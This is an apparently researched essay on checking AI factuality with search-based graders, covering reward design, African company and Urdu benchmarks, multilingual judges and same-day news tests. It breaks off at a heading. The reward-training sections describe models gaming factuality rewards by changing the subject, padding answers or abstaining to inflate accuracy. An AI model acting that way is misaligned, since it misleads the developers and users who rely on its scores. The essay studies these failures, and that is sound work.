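OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports factuality, but only on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. It found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but published the values only in a chart. It later added similar findings for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The card's factuality section doesn't describe the grader.

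The measure of repeated errors is interesting for thinly documented subjects because it starts from what a user knew. Someone from the district may know that the official never held the post, even if no website records it. But users can only flag errors they notice, and people often ask about obscure subjects because they don't know the answer.

Neither card's section on hallucinations breaks the results down by language or region, mentions "unsure" verdicts or reports a new comparison with human raters.

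### A search-using judge that agrees closely with people

The best evidence for such graders comes from *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). Its judge labels a short answer to a question "correct" or "incorrect" after three rounds of searching. In each round, it writes a search query, reads up to three results, summarizes them and notes what is still missing, which it uses to write a better query for the next round.

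Badshah and colleagues tested it on 300 questions from each of five English benchmarks: AmbigQA, HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and FreshQA. Three graduate researchers compared the answers with the reference answers for AmbigQA, which contains many ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4 made the comparison for the other three, which had no human verdicts.

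They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. With the small model GPT-4o-mini both writing and judging the answers, kappa on AmbigQA was 0.38 without search, 0.65 with one plain search and 0.91 with all three rounds. On HotpotQA it rose from 0.38 to 0.70. Without search, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. These models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger judges did better in these tests, so a current model would probably do better still.

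This is much stronger validation than OpenAI's 75%, and it shows that repeated searching can fix many failures of a single search. The choice of search engine also matters a lot. With the same judge and questions, kappa on AmbigQA was 0.91 with one engine, 0.85 with another and 0.70 with a third.

But every question in these benchmarks came with a reference answer, so somebody had already found the facts. The human raters could see that answer, and an undocumented claim wouldn't have one. The results therefore show how the judge performs when coverage (the chance that it finds support for a true claim) is high. Its errors suggest what would happen where coverage is lower. In a sample of 100 cases where the judge disagreed with the humans, Badshah and colleagues attributed 15 to incomplete evidence, especially on recent events with little online coverage. In another 13, the evidence was ambiguous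 or inconclusive, and the judge relied on its own memory and made up a justification. It had no "unsure" option, so it had to give a verdict anyway. The most common cause, with 32 cases, was faulty reasoning from accurate evidence.

### When the verdict becomes a training reward

A grader's mistakes do limited damage if it is only used to measure errors, but if developers train a model on its verdicts, the model changes to suit the grader. OpenAI does not say whether it trained GPT-5 on these factuality verdicts. According to the same system card, though, it did score responses for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and used the score as a reward in training.

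Suppose a model earns +1 for each claim that the checker supports, −1 for each that it doesn't, and nothing for a claim it leaves out. With coverage *c*, a true claim earns on average

*c* × (+1) + (1 − *c*) × (−1) = 2*c* − 1.

At *c* = 0.95, the expected reward for a true claim is +0.9. At *c* = 0.3 it is −0.4, so the model does better by leaving the claim out. This is true however certain the model is, because the reward depends on what the checker finds. When coverage is below one half, a model trained this way learns to avoid true claims as well as false ones.

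A developer might penalize only contradictions. The result then depends on *k*, the probability that the evidence contradicts a false claim, which is much lower for obscure subjects than for famous ones. A third option gives +1 when the evidence supports a claim, −1 when it contradicts the claim and 0 when it does neither. A false claim then earns *f* − *k* on average, where *f* is the false support rate, the chance that the checker finds apparent support for a false claim.

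The table uses illustrative values of *c* = 0.95, *f* = 0.02 and *k* = 0.80 for well-documented subjects, and *c* = 0.30, *f* = 0.15 and *k* = 0.05 for poorly documented ones. It assumes that the evidence never contradicts a true claim.

| Reward | True, well documented | False, well documented | True, poorly documented | False, poorly documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if supported, −1 if not | +0.90 | −0.96 | −0.40 | −0.70 |
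| −1 if contradicted, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.05 |
| +1 if supported, −1 if contradicted, otherwise 0 | +0.95 | −0.78 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

All three rewards work on well-documented subjects. On poorly documented ones, the reward for support discourages true claims, while the reward that punishes only contradictions almost never penalizes invented ones. If the developer also rewards detail, even slightly, the model is encouraged to invent. The three-valued reward encourages invention even without a bonus for detail, because a false claim is more likely to be supported by accident than contradicted.

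### Published rewards based on support

Published methods differ in whether they reward support or punish contradiction. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses one of each as its reinforcement-learning baselines.

The reward for support comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). Rewarding accuracy alone tends to produce short answers, so this method adds a bonus for the number of supported claims. The bonus led to detailed answers that had little to do with the question, so the method also scores relevance. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the main term as *S*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims and *S* is the number the checker labels as supported. They point out that if the search finds no support for a true claim, the claim gets the same label as a false one.

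This formula penalizes true but poorly documented claims more than it appears to. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding another claim raises the expected score only if the checker is more than 73% likely to support it. This threshold equals the answer's current score, so it rises as the model improves. The bonus for supported claims would lower the threshold somewhat, but the released configuration sets that bonus to zero.

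Amatya and colleagues retrained a small open model with this reward and published some of its answers about obscure people. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information on him, then described what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality, on a scale with a maximum just below 1. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Changing the subject to something better documented is the obvious way to earn this reward. OpenAI's relevance rule might not catch the first example, because the words "garden designer" are in the prompt.

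These answers illustrate what the reward favors, but they don't show that the reward taught the model to write this way. Every method that produced long answers also produced many supported but irrelevant claims. The retraining used about a tenth of the published number of steps, and the reward hardly rose. The printed answers also come from a run that omitted the relevance score, although a second run that included it behaved much the same.

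VeriScore, the checker behind this reward, also makes mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two people judge 300 claims it had already labeled. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. At that rate, about a third of the penalties in training would fall on claims that should have been accepted. The source of evidence also had a large effect. Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the biography claims that web search supported, and switching to Wikipedia changed the ranking of the methods. Training against Wikipedia would therefore push a model toward different claims than training against the web.

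### Published rewards based on contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give each whole answer a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer. To stop the model from always choosing the safest reply, they also penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior. When that penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

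Most of the claims that disappeared after training were unsupported, even though, by the calculation above, this grading should let a model invent freely about obscure subjects. The small open model Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6, while the number that the checker supported barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Judging the whole answer at once may be part of the reason. If each invented claim has an independent 5% chance of being contradicted, a biography with one invented claim avoids contradiction 95% of the time, while one with 20 does so only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. In practice, the chance per claim may fall as answers get longer, because the checker has only eight passages for the entire answer.

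The choice of training prompts probably matters as well. Chen and colleagues discarded every prompt for which they found fewer than three documents, because sparse evidence is often too weak for reliable checking. So the model learned caution mostly where mistakes were easy to catch, and it seems to have carried that caution over to the biographies. This may be the most practical workaround, but it means the reward has hardly been tested on sparse evidence. The biography results also count a claim as correct only if the evidence supports it, so some of the claims the model stopped making may have been true but undocumented. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many.

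The model learned to abstain on short questions. It declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it had kept its knowledge.

### Paying for abstention

Some reward schemes give a fixed score for abstaining. KnowRL, which Amatya and colleagues also tested, checks answers against a key and gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering scores higher on average than declining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being marked correct. If a web search replaced the key and could confirm fewer than two thirds of correct answers, even a model that was certain of the truth would do better to decline.

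Abstention can also make a score misleading. The released KnowRL model declined to answer 93% of 500 short factual questions, up from 10% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score excludes declined questions.

The same kind of training can be applied to the checker instead. *Veri-R1* (2025) rewards a checking model for retrieving the right evidence and for choosing the right label from three options, one of which is "not enough info". This encourages the checker to report that it lacks evidence instead of guessing, but the training only works on claims that someone has already labeled correctly.

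## Checking African company facts and Urdu claims

When a model names a source for every claim, the judge only has to read the cited page, so a true claim no longer fails because a search missed the evidence. But a model can cite only what somebody has published, so on a thinly documented subject it should often leave part of its answer blank. Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026), in *Attribute or Abstain*, measured both citation and abstention for companies in African markets, where official registers are only partly online and business directories contradict one another.

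### Company facts in six markets

The benchmark, AfriBizClaims, has 150 queries, 25 for each of six countries. The queries are in English for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, in French for Senegal and in Portuguese for Mozambique. In 84 queries, a user asks for companies of a certain kind, such as three cold-chain logistics firms in Kenya. In the other 66, the user asks about one named company, for example whether Safaricom is operating, what its website is and which city its head office is in. Of these named companies, 42 are real and 24 are invented, with names that match nothing on the web. A system should leave every field about an invented company blank.

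Gibba and colleagues compared three systems that all use the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so any difference in results comes from how the systems search and check. Web retrieval sends the query to Google, and the model answers from the top five pages. Keyword retrieval uses BM25, a standard ranking formula, and searches only a fixed collection of pages that the other two systems had fetched or cited. In both, the prompt tells the model to give a source for each value and to leave the value blank if no source states it. The third system, Konexium V1, is an agent that plans its own searches, visits the websites of candidate companies and is meant to check each candidate's identity and country before reporting anything.

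A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, compared each claim with a saved copy of the page it cites. The model could accept the claim fully or partly, reject it as unsupported, or label it "wrong entity" if the page or the claim was about a different company from the one in the question. It had to quote the deciding sentence to accept a claim, and software checked that the page contained that sentence.

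Citation precision is the share of judged claims that the cited page fully supports. The calculation excludes pages that the judge could not open. For the named companies, Gibba and colleagues also sorted the fields into answerable ones, where the value appears on some public page, and unanswerable ones. They define coverage as the share of answerable fields that a system fills with a supported value. This differs from coverage in the earlier arithmetic, which describes a checker rather than the system that answers.

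| Measure | Keyword retrieval | Web retrieval | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision, averaged over queries | 98% | 98% | 68% |
| Citation precision, over all claims | 98% | 98% | 39% |
| Answerable fields filled with a supported value | 63% | 78% | 0% |
| Unanswerable fields left blank | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| Blank fields that were unanswerable | 73% | 85% | 52% |

Both simple systems left every field about every invented company blank. The agent's two precision figures are very different because most of its bad claims were in a few long answers, all to questions about named companies. It started no research on 45 of those 66 questions. On the other 21 it ran a general search, and in 20 of those cases it reported companies that nobody had asked about. For the invented Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd it returned 17 real firms. The substitutes were mostly consultants, outsourcing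 firms and company-registration services, so the agent had probably taken "Is X registered and operating in Nigeria?" as a request for firms that offer those services.

The agent researched only five of the invented names, and all five led to substitutions like this. It left 89% of unanswerable fields blank, but mostly because it never acted on the requests. On the questions where it did search, the figure was 55%. Its identity checks looked at each candidate separately and did not compare it with the company in the question. The agent did much better when the user asked for a list instead of naming a company. Its precision on those requests was 84%, or 91% without the city field, which it often filled with a whole street address.

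### Precise answers and blank fields

In the earlier arithmetic, low coverage did little harm to positive verdicts as long as false support stayed rare, and the results here were similar. Keyword retrieval filled 31% of the answerable fields for Ghanaian companies and 78% for Kenyan ones, yet both simple systems kept a precision of at least 94% in every country and language. Precision alone therefore doesn't show that most of the answerable Ghanaian fields were missing. The gap between Ghana and Kenya reflects which pages happened to be in the collection, not how well the web documents the two countries, and each country has only 25 queries.

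Precision was this high partly because the model could answer only from the five passages or pages it was given. Precision also measures only whether an answer agrees with the page it cites, so an answer that cites a directory counts as correct even if the directory lists the company in a city it left years ago. Of 19 failed claims sampled from the two simple systems, six gave the location of something else, such as a factory or a job posting, as the company's city, and five confused similar names. For example, an answer about "Dana Pharmaceuticals" cited a list that contains Dana Drugs Limited.

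Blank fields are harder to interpret, because a blank about a real company often did not mean that nothing was public. When web retrieval left a field blank, the field was unanswerable 85% of the time, but that figure includes invented companies, which account for 144 of the unanswerable fields. The published rates imply that web retrieval left about 60 fields blank for real companies, and that a public page stated the value for about half of these. For keyword retrieval, the share was about two thirds.

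### Problems with the scoring

Two authors labeled 102 of the claims together, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the systems. They agreed with the judge on 76 claims, or 75%, the same raw agreement that OpenAI reported for its grader. But Cohen's kappa was −0.04, which means the agreement was no better than chance. The annotators had used one label for 95% of the rows, and the judge had accepted about four fifths of the claims. Two raters labeling at random at those rates would agree about three quarters of the time.

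Gibba and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to the rule for claims about the wrong company. In 18 of the 26 disputed cases, the agent had described a company other than the one in the question. The annotators marked these claims as supported because the page supported them, but the written guide required the label "wrong entity". Applying the rule to the annotators' labels raises kappa to 0.78, but that overrides their judgment, so the paper reports the human check as a failure. The annotators also mislabeled two of five test rows with known answers, in one case accepting a claim whose page had returned an error message.

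A second judge, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5-5, checked the same claims and agreed with the first (kappa 0.94). That makes random misreading by one model unlikely, but both could still have made the same mistake, since they read the same pages under the same instructions.

The disagreement hardly affects the simple systems, whose precision on these claims was between 94% and 100% whoever did the labeling. It matters much more for the agent, whose precision was 97% if a claim only had to match the page it cited, but 50% if the claim also had to be about the right company. I would trust the lower figure, because the authors reviewed 50 of the judge's 340 "wrong entity" labels and found the wrong company every time, although they applied the same rule as the judge.

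The answerability labels have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what is on the web. A field counts as answerable only if a search agent found a page that states the value, or if one of the tested systems cited such a page. Of the 252 fields about real companies, 198 passed, 32 did not, and 22 were left out because they could not be settled. The coverage score therefore omits facts, such as a company's city or line of business, that are recorded only in a registry office or known only to the owner. Web retrieval filled about 154 fields with supported values, which is 78% of the answerable fields but only 61% of all 252. Nobody could fill every field, since some companies have no website to report, but the lower figure is closer to what a user asking about a small firm in Maputo will experience.

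Counting the systems' own citations also helps their scores, since it made 55 of the 198 fields answerable. If web retrieval supplied all 55, it covered 69% of the 143 fields that the search agent found independently.

The first author, Gibba, founded Konexium. Its product came last, so favoritism is not much of a worry. But the result is weak evidence about agents in general, because the test covered one version of an unreleased product, running on one model, with no function for looking up a single named company. Badshah and colleagues found that repeated searching made a judge much more accurate, so more steps can help when the system keeps track of the question.

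### Urdu claims and translated evidence

About 232 million people speak Urdu, yet less than 0.5% of online content is in Urdu. If evidence is missing in Urdu but exists in English, translation is an obvious remedy. Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) built a checker to test this approach in *UrduFactCheck*.

Ahmad and colleagues began by making two datasets out of English ones. GPT-4o drafted the Urdu translations, one native speaker reviewed them and another checked the result. UrduFactBench tests fact-checkers on 1,006 claims, each labeled true or false. The researchers removed English claims labeled "not supported" to leave only those two labels. UrduFactQA has 4,926 questions and tests how accurately models answer factual questions.

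The checker writes two kinds of query for each claim, one that states the claim and one that asks about it without including the claimed fact. Google returns snippets, the short extracts on a results page, and a language model labels the claim true or false, with no option for insufficient evidence.

In the basic version, the checker searches only in Urdu. In the translated version, it turns the query into English, searches, and translates the snippets back into Urdu. A combined version searches in Urdu first and follows a rule:

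- With at least five Urdu snippets, use only those.
- With fewer than five, add translated English snippets.

The rule saves money because translation is the expensive part, but it is based on the number of snippets, regardless of their content, so five Urdu snippets about the wrong cricketer would keep the English evidence out.

Ahmad and colleagues report the share of true claims that the checker labels true and the share of false claims that it labels false. The accuracies below are calculated from those shares. FacTool-QA and BingCheck are two parts of UrduFactBench. The last column gives the accuracy a checker would get by labeling every claim true.

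| Claims | Judge | Urdu only | Five-snippet rule | Translated English | Everything "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | GPT-4o | 63% | 63% | 71% | 76% |
| FacTool-QA | GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 56% | 63% | 76% |
| BingCheck | GPT-4o | 54% | 53% | 59% | 70% |
| BingCheck | GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 62% | 65% | 70% |

Searching in English raised accuracy by four to eight points in all four cases. The five-snippet rule clearly helped in only one. No version was as accurate as labeling every claim true, although that would never catch a false claim. The paper states that every version beats such trivial baselines, which is right only if false claims are given more weight than their share of the data.

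With GPT-4o on FacTool-QA, English evidence raised the checker's coverage of true claims from 63% to 70% and lowered its false support rate from 37% to 25%. On BingCheck, coverage rose from 41% to 55%, but the false support rate also rose, from 14% to 33%, much as it did when Vu and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google. In every version, more than half of the claims that the checker called false were true.

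Ahmad and colleagues also examined 60 errors from each version. Insufficient or inaccurate evidence explained 29 of the errors with Urdu evidence, 20 with translated evidence and 10 with the five-snippet rule. The rule may have improved the evidence without improving the verdicts, because the judge still reasoned badly or relied on outdated memory. But each count is a share of 60 errors rather than of all the claims checked, and the samples are small.

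The checker's low coverage matters most when it grades other models. Ahmad and colleagues used the translated version, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, to score twelve models on UrduFactQA. The best model scored 46% true claims, and open models often scored below 25%. But this checker had marked only 58% of the true claims in FacTool-QA and 55% of those in BingCheck as true. At those rates, a model that never made a mistake would score below 60%. The correction formula from the arithmetic of coverage raises the 46% to 67% with the FacTool-QA rates and 79% with the BingCheck rates. Neither figure is reliable, since the rates may be different on UrduFactQA, but the published scores are probably much too low for the best models.

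### Which claims English sources can settle

The Urdu tests favor translation because every claim came from an English dataset, and dropping the "not supported" claims removed those for which the original checkers had found no adequate evidence. The results show that English sources help with Urdu translations of English claims, but not whether they would help with a claim about a district council in Sindh.

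Tests suggest that translation would help less with local material. *BertaQA* (2024) compares questions about Basque culture with questions about the wider world. Translating them from Basque into English raised the accuracy of Llama 2, an older open model, by 17 to 19 points on the global questions but only 3 to 5 points on the local ones. For versions with extra training in Basque, translation lowered accuracy on the local questions by 14 to 19 points. *UrduMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from Urdu exams and question banks instead of translations. Many models scored 25 to 40 points lower on its Urdu-centered humanities questions than on science and mathematics. Both tests measure what models can answer without searching, not what a search can find, but the models learned from much the same written record that a search covers.

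Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) collected 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English for *AfrIFact*. They lacked suitable health documents in the African languages, so they had people translate English pages from the World Health Organization. English sources can therefore settle all of the health claims. For culture and news, native speakers wrote claims from Wikipedia and news articles in each language, on subjects such as local leaders, food and sports. Some of those facts will also appear in English sources, but others may not.

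Even when the same document exists in every language, a search may find only one version. On the health claims, the search's scores fell by roughly 50% to 70% when it also had to find the versions in other languages. Giving the judge the right sentences did not consistently improve its verdicts. Azime and colleagues suggest that the models often relied on what they had learned in training.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, more cleanly separated errors in finding evidence from errors in judging it. They kept difficult questions in English and translated the supporting documents into eleven other languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. When all the evidence for each question was in a single assigned language, the best agent's accuracy fell from 65% to 42% and its citation precision fell from 86% to 71%. A weaker agent, GPT-OSS-120B, answered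 15% of the questions when it had to search but 85% when it received all the evidence directly, so it could read most of the documents and its main problem was search.

Some people and places have no English name to search for. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks in which the intermediate clues have no usable English or Chinese name in Wikidata. In one, a searcher has to identify a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian to reach the town of Čelinac. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 70%. Of the errors that could be classified, 66% came from failing to search in all the necessary languages, but only 6% came from staying in the original language or falling back on English. The models usually switched languages, but they switched to the wrong ones or stopped too soon.

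Translating the claim can also help a judge that reads a language poorly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fact-checking articles with the verdicts removed. It correctly rejected 18% of false claims in Romanian and 51% after translation into English, compared with 80% for claims originally in English. The model already had the article it needed, so translation only helped it read. *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?* (2024) finds limits to translating Chinese claims and evidence into English, and recommends building language-specific checkers.

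English sources are therefore good for checking claims about medicine, science, world events and large companies, because true claims on these subjects have probably appeared in English. They can also confirm a local claim when they cover it. But if an English search finds nothing about a local official or a village festival, that is very weak evidence against the claim.

### Model judges outside English

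Someone still has to establish that a judge works in the language at hand. To see how often researchers do this, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They found 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mention language models as judges or evaluators. Only 49 of these also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of the 49 used a model to evaluate text in such a setting. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that names a language such as Yorùbá without using one of those terms.

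Of the 33 papers, 19 covered at least one low-resource language, but such languages made up at least half of the total in only eight. Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá were the only languages from sub-Saharan Africa. Fifteen papers relied on judges from a single model family.

Most of the papers (23) compared the judge with human labels or an answer key, but not always in the languages that mattered. One team built a judge of dialogue in five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. Skipping this check in a language is risky because a judge's reliability varies by language. One reviewed study found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the people disagreed with one another, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin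 scripts.

In their review, Doğruöz and colleagues recommend comparing a model judge's ratings with people's in every language where it will be used, and having people evaluate at least a sample of the results. Researchers should also document who those people are and how well they know the language and the subject. They should use a simpler measure instead of a model judge, or alongside one, where it would work as well. For UrduFactQA, that could have meant comparing the models' answers with the reference answers. Doğruöz and colleagues also advise testing cultural knowledge separately from language skill, since a judge can read a sentence fluently and still miss what it means locally.

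AfriBizClaims shows that human checks can also go wrong, even in English, French and Portuguese. Its annotators were not clear enough on what to do when a page supported a claim about the wrong company. A trial round on a few such cases would probably have exposed the confusion before they labeled the rest.

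## Same-day news in six languages

A chatbot has to search the web to answer a question about this morning's news, because the event happened after its training ended. There may be only a few reports to find, perhaps all in one language. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how well six chatbots answer such questions. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top articles from six regional BBC News services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. These services employ local journalists instead of translating an English feed.

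Each day, Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,100. The questions covered details such as the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur. All six chatbots, including Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions on the same day using their own web search.

### Scores with and without answer options

The four best chatbots got more than 90% of the questions right, usually within a day of the BBC's report. So for a prominent story, a search can often find the evidence within a few hours. In 2022, the best search-based systems scored about 60% on RealTimeQA, a roughly similar test built from weekly news quizzes, and by 2024 they scored in the low 80s. All six chatbots have successors, which may do better.

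The answer options helped a lot, though. When Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions with and without options on one day in April, average accuracy was 87% with them and about 70% without. The last two columns below come from their project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*.

| Chatbot | All questions, 14 days | Hindi questions, 14 days | One day, with options | Same day, no options |
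|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 90% | 93% | 78–79% |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 88% | 97% | 82–86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 82% | 93% | 75–77% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 75% | 81% | 65–66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 55% | 69% | 45–47% |

The ranges come from three language models that graded the free answers separately. They agreed on 95% of the answers, but no person checked their grades.

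Turning off web search had a larger effect, cutting accuracy on the English questions from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4 went from less than one error a day to about 12 errors in 25 questions. Even 51% is far above the 20% that guessing would give, because many questions concerned new developments in stories that were already in the models' training data. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot found evidence for it.

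### The Hindi gap

Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% in French and Arabic, 90% in Russian and Turkish, and 91% in English. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives error rates of about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages, excluding GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot. Accuracy in the other four languages was close to that in English, so the chatbots don't have a general problem with news in languages other than English.

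Suzgun and colleagues trace the gap mainly to search. When the search doesn't find the Hindi article, it may return an English page on the same subject with a different figure, and the chatbot answers from that page. In one question, the chatbots had to say what percentage of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. BBC Hindi reported 7%, while English shipping publications give 10–12%. GPT-5 answered 10% and cited an English-language industry portal.

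GPT-5's results support this explanation. Without search, it got about 60% of the Hindi questions right, roughly the same as in English, so they were no harder to answer from memory. But search added only 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in English.

The citations are weaker evidence. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it accounted for only 3.1% of citations. It was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was close to the English level. Relying on English pages evidently does little harm when they contain the right detail, but they probably contain it less often for the stories BBC Hindi covers.

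Part of the gap comes from the choice of topics. BBC Hindi publishes more about local events, transport and education, on which the chatbots did worse in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On education, for example, Hindi still trailed the other languages. The researchers also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have led the search engines to favor English pages, so a user in Delhi might get better results.

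### How the searches failed

Three language models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories by majority vote. The largest category, retrieval failure, accounted for 38.8% of the errors. In these cases, the search returned nothing relevant enough to answer the question. These errors were concentrated on very local details, such as incidents in villages or statements by people few outlets had quoted.

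One question asked when a town councillor in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. The BBC reported that it was after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro apparently never found this. It inferred 15:30 after finding that the lockdown had begun at 13:20 and lasted more than two hours.

Another 32.7% of the errors came from source divergence, where the chatbot answered from a relevant page that gave different details. The page might be in another language, as with the mariners, or cover a different quantity, such as crude oil imports instead of all imports. The answer matches the cited page, so checking it against that page would not reveal the problem.

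The other six categories together made up 28.5%. In 9.2% of the errors, the chatbot had the right information but gave its answer in the wrong form, and in 8.2% it overrode the evidence with its own reasoning. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source.

These shares are approximate because the three classifiers all agreed on only 55% of the errors, and nobody compared their labels with human ones. A retrieval failure could also mean either that the search missed a page it could reach or that it could reach no page with the answer. The BBC article always existed, but the BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its pages.

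The categories also suggest that English substitutes explain less of the Hindi gap than the mariner example implies. Source divergence made up about 39% of the errors in both Hindi and French, but Hindi had nearly twice as many errors. Source divergence therefore affected about 8% of all Hindi answers and 4.4% of all French ones, which accounts for 3.6 points of the 9.6-point gap between the two languages. English substitutes are only one form of source divergence, so unless many retrieval failures also involved English pages, most of the gap must have other causes, probably searches that found nothing useful.

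### Questions with a false premise

Real users misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also wrote English questions that each contained one false detail. One stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. In fact, his father, the civil rights leader, had died. The right choice was a sixth option, "None of the above", but GPT-5 gave the son's name and didn't mention the mistake.

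Four chatbots each answered 100 of these questions. A chatbot counted as detecting the false premise if, in its reasoning, it explicitly pointed out or corrected the false detail.

| Chatbot | Normal questions correct | False-premise questions correct | False premise detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
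| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Detecting the false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Claude must have detected the false premise but still chosen a wrong answer in at least 32 cases. Grok chose the right answer at least 11 times without pointing out the false premise. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's search often found the correct facts anyway.

Detection is probably more important for oversight, because a grader can reject a false claim without knowing the right answer. Gemini and Claude did fairly well at detection, and GPT-5 did badly. The test covered only four days of English news, and other kinds of mistakes could give different results.

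### When the answer key follows one source

The BBC is a favorable case for most of these systems because it is well known, search engines index it thoroughly, and other outlets report many of the same facts. A small regional newspaper would be harder to find. The test also didn't include false stories that spread before anyone has checked them.

Access to the BBC also varied by company. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of responses, while Claude never did. This may reflect how closely each company follows the BBC's restrictions more than how well its search works. The scoring didn't require a BBC citation, and Claude still reached 90% using other sources. But a chatbot that couldn't open the BBC's pages couldn't have found a detail that only the BBC had reported.

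An answer could also count as wrong just because the BBC gave a different figure. The BBC put the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek* at about six million. Grok averaged the season figures on Wikipedia, got 4.95 million and chose five million. The BBC put US tariff revenue in 2025 at $240 billion, while Gemini 3 Pro found figures from $240 billion to $320 billion and chose the highest.

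Even the answer about mariners may have been right. According to News On AIR's *India becomes world's second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026), an industry report put India's share at 6% in 2021 and 12.16% in 2026. If the share rose steadily, GPT-5's 10% was closer to the truth in February 2026 than the BBC's 7%.

Nobody has counted how many answers were wrong only in this sense, but the error categories give a rough limit. If every answer classed as source divergence were counted as correct, the overall error rate would fall from 11.9% to 8.0%, and the Hindi rate would fall from 20.7% to 12.7%, still well above the overall rate.

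### Why a grader might repeat the error

Suzgun and colleagues tested systems that answer questions, so their results don't show how a web-connected grader would perform. But we can infer that a grader with the same search tools would share many of these errors.

Take another question about Tumbler Ridge. The BBC reported that six of the nine people killed were children. GPT-5 answered five and cited a page from *People* magazine. Suppose that the BBC was right and that a grader now checks GPT-5's answer:

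1. The grader searches for the claim that five of the victims were children. This query resembles GPT-5's original one but now includes the wrong number, which favors pages that repeat it.
2. The same search engine will probably return the same *People* page near the top.
3. The grader reads a respectable page that states the claim, and marks the claim as supported.

The grader has made no mistake in reading or reasoning. If another chatbot had correctly answered "six", the grader could have rejected that answer because of the same page. When the first search found nothing useful, the grader's search will probably find nothing either, so it will return "not enough evidence".

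A grader from another company might not help much, because similar wrong substitutions appeared in the Hindi answers of chatbots from all four companies.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 Hindi answers are wrong. At the study's rate, 77 of them would come from source divergence. If the grader finds the same misleading page in 80% of those cases and supports 2% of the other wrong answers, it would support about 64 of the 200, a false support rate of 32% instead of 2%. With a coverage of 0.8, it would also support 640 of the 800 correct answers. About 91% of supported answers would therefore be correct, instead of 99%.

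A developer could easily miss this problem by testing the grader on made-up false claims. Few web pages will support those claims, so the false support rate will look low. But many of the model's own errors came from a page that the grader can also find.

A grader may well do better than this, because it can concentrate on one claim, run several searches and look for sources that disagree. Tests are needed to show how much this helps.

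### Tests with shared search results

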